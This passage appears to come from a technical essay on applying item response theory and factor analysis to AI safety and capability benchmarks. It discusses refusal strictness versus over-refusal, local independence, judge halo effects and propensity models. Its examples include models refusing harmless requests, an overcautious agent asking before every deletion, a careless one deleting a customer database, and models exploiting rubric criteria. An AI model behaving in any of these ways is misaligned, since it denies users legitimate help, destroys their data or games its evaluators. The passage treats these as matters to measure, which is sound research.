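A single factor clearly does not fit the data, but the choice between two and three is harder. CFI and one form of parallel analysis support three factors, while another form supports two. RMSEA improves with every added factor but never reaches the usual standard, which is a known weakness of RMSEA when there are few scores to analyse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use three factors but consider only "at least two" a robust conclusion.

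They also fitted multidimensional IRT models to the individual items, so that any item could depend on several traits. Going from one trait to two raised the log-likelihood of held-out models' answers by 14,718. A third trait added 6,794 and a fourth 2,286. The two-trait model had the best BIC, a criterion that penalizes extra parameters.

The next table shows how the three factors group the benchmarks.

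| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | How responses are graded | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
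| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Text-similarity score | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Harm that depends on context | String matching | Contextual harm |

The refuse-or-answer problem is clear in these data. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank AI models in nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too. In terms of the earlier formula, these models differed more in strictness than in discernment.

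A shared label is a poor guide to whether benchmarks measure the same trait. Five of the benchmarks are supposed to test the refusal of harmful requests, but they are spread over all three factors. The truthfulness and refusal strictness factors are almost uncorrelated (0.01), while contextual harm and refusal strictness correlate at 0.65.

The factor names are also tentative. In an online summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the researchers say that they "eyeballed" the names and that these could use more validation. The table gives one reason to doubt the names, because the factors also follow the grading method. The two contextual-harm benchmarks are the only ones graded by string matching, so that factor may partly reflect how AI models phrase their refusals. Grading is less likely to explain the negative correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, since a shared grading method would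 normally make scores agree more.

### A bias test that tracks reasoning

The factors also depend on which benchmarks an analyst includes. *BenchMIRT* (2026), a multidimensional IRT method from the research institute Ai2, combined ten safety benchmarks with six reasoning benchmarks, covering more than 34,000 questions and 100 AI models with public weights, all released by March 2025. Without information about what each benchmark was meant to measure, the method found two main dimensions, which Ai2 calls general reasoning and safety. Both appeared again each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

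The table shows how strongly some of the benchmark scores correlate with each dimension. It leaves out the signs of the correlations with the safety dimension because the direction of that dimension is arbitrary.

| Benchmark | Correlation with general reasoning | Size of correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (expert knowledge) | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.32 | 0.90 |
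| XSTest (refusal and over-refusal) | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP (dangerous knowledge) | −0.89 | 0.21 |

BBQ tests whether AI models rely on stereotypes, and evaluators usually count it as a safety benchmark. One of its questions is about a grandfather and a grandson trying to book an Uber. To answer it, a model has to keep track of who did what, as well as avoid assumptions about age. A low BBQ score may therefore reflect weak reading comprehension more than bias.

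WMDP covers knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system, and here a model passes by *not* providing that knowledge. Models that reason better therefore score lower. A safety average that included both benchmarks would reward reasoning on BBQ and penalize it on WMDP.

A single benchmark can also measure more than one trait. Most of HarmBench measures safety, but its copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, measure reasoning more than safety. The same is true of the 250 harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, whose other 2,000 prompts test whether a model resists attempts to get round its safeguards.

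Ai2 found one main safety dimension, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found two or three. The results are compatible because, when a set of benchmarks includes reasoning as well as safety, the contrast between the two accounts for much of the variation, and finer distinctions within safety account for less of it. Ai2 says that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions.

### A one-dimensional response model does not separate the traits

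If a pass rate mixes two traits, a one-dimensional response model can't separate them, because it has only one number, θ, for each AI model.

In the ten-criterion example, the Rasch model gives the same θ to the AI model that refuses everything and the one that answers everything, since both pass five criteria. The 2PL gives them different values of θ, but in a way few evaluators would want. If AI models differ mainly in strictness, the best single number for predicting their answers is strictness, so the fitted discriminations will be positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones. The table uses discriminations of 1 and −1, with all difficulties at zero.

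| AI model | Harmful passed | Harmless passed | Pass rate | Σ a_j x_j | θ, 2PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 5 | 0 | 50% | 5 | Highest possible |
| Right every time | 5 | 5 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong every time | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 5 | 50% | −5 | Lowest possible |

The model that is right every time gets the same θ as the model that is wrong every time, and both rank below the model that refuses everything. This θ measures strictness reasonably well, but it is a much worse measure of caution than the pass rate.

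The same pattern appears in the real data. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a single trait to all their items, HarmBench loaded at +0.92 and SORRY-Bench at +0.90, but OR-Bench-Hard loaded at −0.64. On that scale, answering harmless requests lowers an AI model's θ.

Requiring all discriminations to be positive would not solve the problem. The fit would push the discriminations of the harmless criteria towards zero, and θ would measure little besides the refusal of harmful requests. The single factor that McNeish and Wolf fitted to verbal and speed tests had much the same fault, since it hardly measured speed.

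Which trait θ mostly measures depends on the sample of AI models. If the models differed more in discernment than in strictness, the same ten criteria would all get positive discriminations, and θ would mostly measure discernment. It also depends on how many items measure each trait. θ will usually reflect a trait measured by 90 of 100 items more than one measured by the other 10. When an evaluator uses IRT weights on a mixed benchmark, what the score measures therefore depends on which AI models and items were chosen.

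The more direct remedy is to report two scores. The first model refused 5 of 5 harmful requests and answered 0 of 5 harmless ones. These two scores describe its results completely and don't require an item response model.

### The case for mixed scores

A score that mixes several traits can still be worth reporting. Classical test theory allows such scores, and Sijtsma and colleagues argue that one can be justified if it predicts a practical outcome.

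For the ten-criterion benchmark, one such outcome is how often an AI model responds appropriately in use. Suppose 5% of the borderline requests it receives are harmful. The model that refuses everything would respond appropriately 5% of the time, and the one that answers everything would do so 95% of the time. A plain average of the two halves would predict these rates badly, and an average with weights of 0.05 for the harmful half and 0.95 for the harmless half would predict them well, though neither average measures a single trait.

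An evaluator might reject the second set of weights because helping with a harmful request is much worse than refusing a harmless one. In that case the choice of weights is a value judgment. With the same 5% share, equal weights make one harmful answer count as much as 19 needless refusals, since 0.05 × 19 = 0.95. Someone who thinks the right ratio is 100 to 1 can change the weights and explain why.

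Fonseca Rivera and colleagues accept that checklist scores can be legitimate. They say that any combined safety score involves a choice about how to value different outcomes, and they ask evaluators to justify their weights and to report abilities separately where the benchmarks measure distinct ones.

They are more doubtful about composites whose parts correlate negatively. One composite averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, which had a mean correlation of −0.18 with each other. A 25-item adaptive test reproduced this composite's ranking with a correlation of 0.79. After they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, the mean correlation between the three benchmarks rose to 0.78, and the adaptive test's correlation with the composite's ranking rose to 0.96.

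The reversed composite is easier to estimate because it measures one thing, strictness. But models also score higher on it when they refuse harmless requests. An evaluator who wants models to be both safe and useful should prefer the original direction, even though that score takes more items to estimate well. Consistency between the parts of a score is desirable under the trait claim, but under the checklist claim, a negative correlation is a reason to publish the parts next to the total, because the total will hide large differences between models.

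Whether benchmarks measure one trait or several also affects how researchers can validate them. Researchers often validate a capability benchmark by checking that its results agree with those of other benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) considers this test ill-posed for safety benchmarks, because they target different kinds of harm rather than one underlying competence.

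### Capability benchmarks share a strong factor

The case for summarising AI models with a single number is strongest for capability scores. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 configurations of recent AI models (the same model at two reasoning settings counts as two) on 12 benchmarks, including tests of academic knowledge, coding and paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, because the first eigenvalue was above the value for random data (9.53 compared with 1.79) and the second was below it (0.91 compared with 1.57).

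*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for 156 AI models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis again gave one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. Both studies took their scores from the organization Artificial Analysis, so they are not fully independent.

Zhu also tested how much information a single number leaves out. He predicted AI models' scores on each of four economic benchmarks from their scores on the other 11. A plain average explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically clear with the linear methods, which predicted best, but with methods based on decision trees the average did better than the three factors. This suggests that the benchmarks contain some structure that a single number doesn't capture and that parallel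 analysis did not detect. For most purposes, though, a plain average captures most of what distinguishes these models.

Other analyses have found more factors. Zhu mentions one that found three and another, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), that found eight in the results of 60 models on 44 tasks. The count of eight came from a less strict rule for keeping factors. Because the number of factors depends partly on the method, a report that gives the number should also name the rule.

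A strong general factor may not be a general ability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that early AI models were bad at everything and later ones are good at everything, so scores on any two benchmarks will correlate in a sample spanning several years. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* concludes that the dominant factor on the Open LLM Leaderboard is largely a proxy for model size. According to Zhu, adjusting the leaderboard scores for size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

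The sizes of recent models are mostly unpublished, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. In a three-factor analysis, this lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so it could be zero. Krakauer found that the first component's share on four benchmarks was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It was 64% for those released from September 2024, when models built for step-by-step reasoning arrived. But only four models from the later period had complete results. Four models can produce at most three components, so the first would have a large share even if the benchmarks were unrelated.

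We have good reason to expect the general factor to be weaker among AI models of the same age, though neither result proves that it is weakening. In the refuse-or-answer example, a correlation of 0.6 fell to zero when the models differed less in discernment. Comparing only models released at about the same time removes much of the variation in overall ability, so it could also lower the correlations between capability benchmarks. A buyer choosing between two models released in the same month therefore has more reason to look at the separate benchmark scores than someone comparing models released three years apart.

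## Criteria that pass or fail together: local independence

A rubric for medical answers might include the criteria "recommends emergency care" and "tells the user to call an ambulance". Most answers will pass both or fail both, so the second result adds little information. The pass rate still counts both results, and an item response model treats them as separate evidence.

Local independence, the assumption that lets a response model multiply the probabilities in a row of answers, rules this out. For any two items i and j, it requires that

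P(pass both | θ) = P_i(θ) × P_j(θ)

Local independence applies only among AI models at the same trait level. Across all models, the items of a good test should correlate, because they depend on the same trait. Suppose half the models are at θ = −2 and half at θ = 2, and two Rasch items both have b = 0. The weak models pass each item 12% of the time and the strong ones 88%. The items correlate at 0.58 across all models, but they are independent within each half.

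If AI models all have a 70% chance of passing each of two items, then under local independence 49% of them pass both. If the items instead correlate at 0.5 among these models, 59.5% pass both. A model that passed the first item then has an 85% chance of passing the second, compared with 35% for a model that failed the first.

AI tests can break local independence in several ways.

| What the items share | Why θ does not fully predict the results |
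|---|---|
| One response | An AI model that misreads the prompt fails several rubric lines at once |
| One passage | Some models know more about the passage's subject than others of equal ability |
| Nearly the same wording | A model that can answer one version can usually answer the other |
| One judge | The judge's overall impression of a response affects every criterion |
| One correct answer | A model that favours "Yes" passes the items where "Yes" is right and fails the rest |

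### A hundred criteria, the information of 33

Suppose a benchmark has 100 criteria in 20 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within groups and none between them. For groups of m criteria with correlation ρ, the variance of the pass rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as for independent criteria. In this example the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the effective number of criteria is 100/3, or about 33. At a pass rate of 70%, the formula for independent criteria gives a standard error of 4.6 points, but the correct figure is 7.9.

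Writing more criteria for the same 20 groups could not raise the effective number above 40, while adding 20 new groups of five would double it to 67.

Evaluators rarely know ρ, but they can estimate the error from the results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. To calculate one, subtract the pass rate p from each result, add up the differences within each group, and square each group's total:

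SE = (1/n) × √(Σ_groups (Σ_items in group (x_j − p))²)

Miller calculated both kinds of error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
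| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in ten languages | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

These ratios reflect shared difficulty as well as violations of local independence. A hard passage lowers every AI model's results on all the questions about it, and IRT can account for that by giving those questions high difficulties. The clustered error includes this shared difficulty, as an error margin for the pool claim should. Much of it cancels when two AI models answer the same questions, so Miller also gives a clustered formula for the differences between their results. The remaining dependence mostly has causes other than difficulty, such as one model knowing more about a passage's subject.

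Clustered standard errors are reliable only with a reasonable number of groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions and found that clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow on small benchmarks. A Bayesian model that let each group have its own pass rate gave intervals of about the right width. In the extreme case of 20 criteria on a single response, there is only one group, so the differences from p add up to zero and the formula gives a standard error of exactly zero. Adding criteria to that response would not fix this, so an evaluator needs more responses.

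### One behaviour, counted five times

Dependence between criteria can also distort the score. Suppose five of a rubric's ten criteria describe the same behaviour in different words, and the other five describe separate behaviours. An AI model that shows only the repeated behaviour scores 50%, while one that shows only four of the other five scores 40%. If each of the six behaviours counted once, the first model would score 17% and the second 67%.

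The ordering theorem can also fail when criteria are repeated. A rubric that includes one criterion three times and two others once each gives the same scores as the earlier rubric with criteria worth 3, 1 and 1 points. On that rubric, AI models with three points were less likely to be strong than those with two.

Under the checklist claim, repeating a criterion may be a legitimate way to give it more weight. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a method in which language models write criteria from several roles. The method removes exact duplicates but keeps similar criteria, because a point that several roles raise independently may be important. This is a reasonable argument for a higher weight, though an explicit weight would be easier to check. The argument doesn't justify treating the repeated criteria as independent evidence when calculating an error margin.

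*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests treating a criterion as redundant if removing it changes only how points are allocated, not what the rubric evaluates. By this test, "valid JSON" and "has required keys" are not redundant, because they check different things. They are still dependent, since output that isn't valid JSON will normally fail both. A rubric can therefore have no redundant criteria and still violate local independence.

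Repeated criteria also matter in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a method that randomly leaves out criteria so that an AI model can't learn to exploit particular ones. If five criteria repeat a requirement and the method drops each with probability 0.5, the requirement disappears only about 3% of the time. The method can therefore group similar criteria and drop each group as a whole.

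### Copies that look highly discriminating

Item response theory doesn't fix either problem. In the Rasch model, 100 items with difficulties equal to an AI model's θ give a standard error of 0.20 for θ. If the 100 items are 20 items copied five times each, the correct standard error is 0.45. The Rasch estimate of θ depends only on the sum score, so it counts the copied behaviour as many times as the pass rate does.

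The 2PL can make the weighting worse. It estimates an item's discrimination from how closely the item's results follow those of the other items, and a copy follows its original very closely. Suppose three items all have a true discrimination of about 1, but the first two are near-copies with a tetrachoric correlation of 0.9, and each correlates with the third at 0.25. A one-factor model reproduces these correlations exactly with loadings of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.26, which correspond to 2PL discriminations of about 5.1, 5.1 and 0.46.

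The 2PL's weighted total therefore gives the copied behaviour 22 times the weight of the third item, whereas the pass rate gives it only twice as much. The distortion is smaller in a longer test, because the copies' discrimination estimates must also fit their weaker correlations with many other items. It is still worth checking whether the benchmark contains a near-copy of a very discriminating item before treating that item as a good one.

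### Looking for leftover correlations

The standard check for local independence is Yen's Q3. The analyst fits a response model, subtracts each expected result P_j(θ) from the actual result, and correlates these differences for each pair of items across the AI models. Under local independence, Q3 averages slightly below zero, about −1/(n − 1) for n items, because the analyst estimates θ from the same answers. One common rule, which *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) follows, is to flag pairs whose Q3 is at least 0.2 above the average.

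Li and colleagues applied this check to their benchmarks. On HellaSwag, the average Q3 was 0.004, and about 1% of pairs were more than 0.20 above the average. They conclude that local independence holds reasonably well and that the exceptions probably share a template or topic. The average is weak evidence for this, because estimating θ from the same answers pushes it towards zero anyway. The share of pairs above the threshold is more informative, and 1% isn't negligible. In a bank of 5,600 items, each item would be dependent on about 56 others on average.

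A high Q3 can have different causes. Hardy and colleagues point out that an unmodelled habit, such as how well an AI model follows the required answer format, can leave correlations between items with no content in common. An unmodelled second trait can do the same. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025), on university grades, simulated data with two traits and found that a method that ignored the second trait produced an average of 124 flagged pairs out of 190, compared with 46 for a multidimensional IRT model. The cookbook's rule is to merge flagged courses, but with so many flags, merging would hide the second trait instead of measuring it.

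The most direct evidence for rubrics comes from *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined four rubric datasets, mostly in medicine and science, with 48 responses to each prompt. GPT-5.5 judged each criterion in a separate call. They estimated each response's quality from its results, then compared the Q3 values with those from simulated data that satisfied local independence. Among pairs of criteria with little wording in common, 3.7% had an unusually high Q3, the same share as in the simulations. Among the pairs with the most similar wording, 18.5% did, compared with 11.2% in the simulations.

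This suggests that most criteria are close to independent once the quality of the response is known. But an evaluator who scores an AI model needs the criteria to be independent given the model's trait level, and the same model can respond well to a prompt on one attempt and poorly on the next. The plain correlation between criteria across those attempts is therefore more relevant. It averaged 0.09, and at that correlation 12 criteria carry only about as much information as six independent ones, since 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.09) is about 6.

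### One score per group, or a testlet model

The simplest remedy is to average the criteria within each group and then average the groups. Each behaviour then counts once, and the standard error is calculated from the spread of the group scores. An evaluator can also treat a group's total, say from 0 to 5, as one graded item in a response model. Another option is to set a pass mark for each group, such as three criteria out of five. As with other graded answers, a pass mark loses detail but can restore the full ordering guarantee.

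A testlet model keeps the separate items. A testlet is a group of items that share something, such as a passage or a question. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, used such a model to measure how well 17 language models grade students' short science answers. Each student answer is an item, and a grader passes it by choosing the same one of five labels as the experts. Many of the answers respond to the same question, so Cong and colleagues added a term to the Rasch model:

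P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − b_j + u_ig))

Here u_ig is how much better or worse grader i does on question g than its general ability predicts. Suppose a grader's θ equals the difficulty of two answers to the same question, and u is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The grader's chance of passing is then either 73% for both answers or 27% for both, so its two results correlate at 0.21, but they are independent once u is known.

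The extra terms add many parameters, so Cong and colleagues penalized large values of u more heavily than large values of θ or b. They didn't use the 2PL, which would have added a discrimination parameter for every student answer.

Their estimates of grading ability seem very stable. They split the answers at random into two halves, estimated the graders' abilities from each half, and found correlations above 0.99. But they split the answers within each question, so both halves covered the same questions, and a grader that happened to suit those questions would do well in both. Putting different questions in each half would be a better test of whether the ranking applies to new questions.

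### When one judge marks everything

Grouping criteria by topic doesn't help if the same judge marks every group. Teachers' marks often show a halo effect, in which a marker's overall impression of an essay influences the separate marks for grammar, structure and argument. AI judges may show the same effect. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports correlations of 0.45 to 0.74 between five rubric criteria. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) reports correlations above 0.93 for most criteria with popular AI judges on the benchmark Arena-Hard Auto. These correlations don't prove a halo effect, because an answer that is good in one respect is often good in others.

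In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) analysed the marks that twelve language models gave 977 Portuguese essays on five competencies. After subtracting the marks predicted by each essay's overall quality and each judge's severity, Sunkavalli found an average correlation of 0.26 between the competencies, with judges ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. When six of the cheaper judges marked each competency in a separate call, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

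Human markers are not clearly less prone to halo than AI judges. On two sets of English essays, no AI judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two trained human markers. The estimates depend heavily on how the analyst calibrates them, so halo figures from different studies cannot safely be compared. The same human markers had halo estimates of 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them alone, and 0.36 to 0.59 when the analysis included the AI judges.

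Another reason to judge criteria separately is that the verdict on one criterion can depend on which others are judged with it. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared separate and joint judging on HealthBench. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, 89% of the individual verdicts were the same either way, but the whole set of verdicts matched for only 36% of the samples. Repeating the evaluation with a different random seed changed at most 2% of the verdicts, so random variation can't explain the gap. These results don't show that joint judging makes criteria agree more.

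Separate calls can't remove a judge's lasting preference for a particular AI model, for example because it likes that model's style. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that with one judge, the reliability of the scores approaches a ceiling as the number of items grows:

σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

Here σ_s² is the variance between the AI systems, and σ_sj² is the variance due to particular judges favouring particular systems. If σ_sj² is a third of σ_s², the ceiling is 0.75. In the study's data, two judges with 30 items reached a reliability of 0.75, the same as one judge with 77 items, and a single judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of items.

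Common reliability coefficients don't reveal this kind of problem and can even rise when criteria are repeated. One of them, KR-20, estimates the reliability of a pass/fail test from the correlations between its items. KR-20 is 0.50 for ten equally hard criteria that all correlate with each other at 0.09. Adding an exact copy of each criterion raises it to 0.76, although the copies add no new information. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the number of question groups and the average correlation between checklist lines alongside any such coefficient.

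### Items with the same correct answer

Items can be dependent even if no judge is involved and their content differs. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed the results of 1,348 AI models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. They used a latent space item response model, which places AI models and items on the same two-dimensional map:

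ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ + β − d

Here β is the item's easiness and d is the distance between the AI model and the item. Two items end up close together if the same AI models do unexpectedly well or badly on both. The program that drew the map was not given the correct answers, but items from the same task often clustered by correct answer. Items with "Yes" or "No" answers scored 0.96 and items with letter answers scored 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means that all of an item's ten nearest neighbours in its task share its correct answer.

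One of the tasks, Web of Lies, asks whether a person is telling the truth.

| AI model | Passed where "Yes" is correct (122 items) | Passed where "No" is correct (128 items) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 122 | 0 | 49% |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 | 128 | 51% |
| calme | 111 | 118 | 92% |

BgGPT's results on one "Yes" item and one "No" item would have been enough to predict its other 248 results. The pass rate still puts it near chance because the two answers are almost equally common. If "Yes" had been correct for 80% of the items, answering "Yes" every time would have scored 80%.

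Luo and colleagues then added a term for how well each AI model does on items that share the same correct answer. They ranked the models with and without this term, keeping the other estimates the same. A small Phi-3 model had passed 3,253 items and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had passed 3,239. Without the answer term, the Phi-3 model fell from 396th to 814th and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. These are extreme cases. The median model moved 61 places, or 22 when they let the answer term differ between tasks.

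The adjusted ranking is not necessarily better. Items whose correct answer is "No" may require different reasoning from those whose answer is "Yes", in which case the adjustment would also remove real differences in ability. Luo and colleagues tested a similar adjustment on 17 AI models and four multiple-choice benchmarks. They picked each model's answer by comparing the probabilities it gave to the option labels, such as A or B. They then compared the resulting ranking of models with a reference ranking based on the probabilities of the options' full text, without labels. The adjustment lowered the correlation between the two rankings from 0.98 to 0.88.

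## When passing more does not mean more of the trait: monotonicity

An AI agent that clears out a company's old files can fail a criterion such as "asks for confirmation only before deletions that cannot be undone" by being either too careless or too careful. A careless agent deletes the customer database along with the temporary files, and an overcautious one asks permission before every deletion.

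Such a criterion violates monotonicity, the assumption that the chance of passing an item never falls as the trait rises. The ordering theorem relies on this assumption, and ordinary item response models usually build it in. Hofmann and colleagues, for example, allow only positive discriminations.

Monotonicity is usually a reasonable assumption for abilities, since knowing more mathematics rarely makes a mathematics question harder. *Zipbench* (2026) describes a check in which 20 language models repeatedly answered the questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge. Each model's success rate fell as the questions got harder, as expected if the response curves rise with ability. However, these success rates are averages over questions of similar difficulty, which could hide a few questions with falling curves.

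### Too little and too much

For dispositions such as caution, deference or assertiveness, the best level is often in the middle. Let θ be an agent's caution, with zero as the best level for the file-deletion criterion. The response curve is near zero on the far left, where agents delete everything without asking, peaks at θ = 0, and falls back to near zero on the far right, where agents ask about everything. The table shows three AI models on ten criteria with this curve.

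| AI model | Caution (θ) | Chance of passing each criterion | Expected pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | −2 | 0.07 | 7% |
| Balanced | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Timid | 2 | 0.07 | 7% |

The pass rate identifies the balanced model, which is enough for an evaluator making the checklist claim about appropriate behaviour. But it fails as a measure of caution because it gives the least and most cautious models the same score. A developer who saw only the 7% pass rate would not know whether to train the model to ask more or less often.

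The Rasch model and the 2PL can't separate the reckless model from the timid one either. On the refuse-or-answer benchmark, the criteria measured opposed traits, so an evaluator could at least tell the models apart by which criteria each passed. Here both models tend to fail the same criteria.

One remedy is to split the criterion into "asks before deletions that cannot be undone" and "deletes temporary files without asking". A more cautious model is more likely to pass the first and less likely to pass the second, so the two models now fail different criteria. Alternatively, the grader can record whether each failure came from too little caution or too much.

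### A response model for propensities

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a response model for propensities, by which they mean systematic tendencies in behaviour. Each item has a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

P(θ) = A × 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − l)) × 1 / (1 + e^−a(u − θ))

The first fraction is a 2PL curve that rises around l, and the second is a falling one around u. Their product is high only when θ lies between l and u. If u is infinite, the second fraction equals 1 and the formula becomes the ordinary 2PL, so it also covers abilities.

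The product of the two fractions never reaches 1, and its peak is lower when the limits are close together, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues set the constant A to make the peak exactly 1. They also make narrow curves steeper by replacing a with a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the distance between the limits. With a = 1 and limits at −1 and 1, the adjusted slope is 2.72 and A is 1.14. The chance of passing is then 1 at θ = 0, 0.57 at either limit and 0.07 at −2 or 2, as in the table above.

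A peak of 1 means that an AI model with the ideal propensity never fails for any other reason. The researchers therefore used 1,412 easy questions. The questions cover risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red or blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. GPT-4.1 followed written rubrics to set each question's limits on a scale from −3 to 3. In one question, a researcher can choose a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, or a 75.2% chance of $515. The limits for this question are −1 and 3, because only someone with a fairly strong taste for risk would turn down the $500.

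The researchers then used system prompts to push twelve language models in either direction, at seven strengths, and estimated θ from the answers. The correlation between the prompted and estimated levels was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. For introversion, only four of the twelve models reached 0.9. When told to be extremely introverted, Nemotron received an estimate of 2.74 on the *extraverted* side, further out than the 1.76 it received when told to be extremely extraverted. The report treats this as resistance to the prompt. Another possible explanation is that a model that fails nearly every item could be at either extreme, so the likelihood can have a peak on each side. Items with limits in different places help to prevent this. For example, an item with limits at 1 and 3 would separate the timid agent from the reckless one.

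Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether propensities help predict which questions a language model will get right. They used 360 reading questions, half of which could not be answered from the passage. They made the predictions with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and scored them by AUROC. This is the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen pass a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing scores 0.5.

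| Test | AUROC, abilities only | Gain from adding propensities |
|---|---|---|
| 360 reading questions, nine models | 0.68 on average | about 0.02 |
| Six existing benchmarks, predicting new questions | not listed | 0.0015 (not significant) |
| Six existing benchmarks, predicting a benchmark left out of training | not listed | 0.019 |

The gain on unfamiliar benchmarks is small but appears in 10 of 12 models. This shows that rating questions for propensities is useful, but not that the hill-shaped formula is right, because a random forest can learn almost any relation between the limits and success. In a more specific test, replacing each pair of limits with its midpoint lowered the AUROC on the reading questions by about 0.01 to 0.02, so the width of the acceptable range also carries some information.

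### Items that catch one kind of failure

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to 28 propensities, including cooperativeness, need for power and conformity. Half of its 8,376 items test for too little of the propensity and half for too much, with three thresholds for each kind, so no item has both a lower and an upper limit inside the scale. The table shows how an AI model would score if its answers followed the limits exactly.

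| Propensity level | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pass rate | 50% | 67% | 83% | 100% | 83% | 67% | 50% |
| After reversing the items that catch too much | 0% | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 100% |

The plain pass rate measures how close a model is to neutral. Reversing half the items makes it measure the propensity itself, and every response curve then rises, as the ordering theorem requires. An evaluator who writes items this way can therefore measure either one with a simple count.

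The items still need testing on AI systems. So far Romero and colleagues have only checked them for consistency, by asking GPT-5.1 to set the limits without seeing the intended ones. Both of its limits matched the intended ones exactly for 30.5% of the items and were within one level for 83.2%.

### Attitudes and votes

Researchers who measure attitudes have long used models with hill-shaped curves, called unfolding or ideal-point models. In *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models*, Lei and Rodriguez (2026) describe the idea behind the most popular one, the generalized graded unfolding model of 2000. People may disagree with a statement because their view is too far from it in either direction. Someone who wants to abolish prisons and someone who wants far more of them would both reject the statement "prison sentences are about right".

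This can also happen with yes-or-no data. *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* (2023) reports that an unfolding model fitted the votes of US Supreme Court justices substantially better than traditional scaling models, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

More recently, *Microstate Response Model* (2026) proposed requiring monotonicity only of the test as a whole, so that the curves of single items can dip in places. The ten caution criteria would still fail this weaker requirement, because the chance of passing all ten also falls once caution goes past the best level.

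### Wrong answer keys

A response curve can also fall on an ordinary ability test if the answer key is wrong. If the correct answer to a four-option question is C but the key lists B, models that pick at random pass 25% of the time and models that always pick C always fail. Reversed scoring has a similar effect, for example when a script counts refusals of harmless requests as passes.

A few wrong keys do little harm to a ranking by pass rate. If an AI model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, and a share m of the keys is wrong, its expected pass rate is

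(1 − m)k + (1 − k)/4

The expected pass rate rises with k as long as fewer than three quarters of the answers in the key are wrong. If 5% are wrong, the gap between two AI models shrinks by about 7%. The greater danger is at the top of the leaderboard, where a model that has memorized the faulty key can score higher than one that answers every question correctly.

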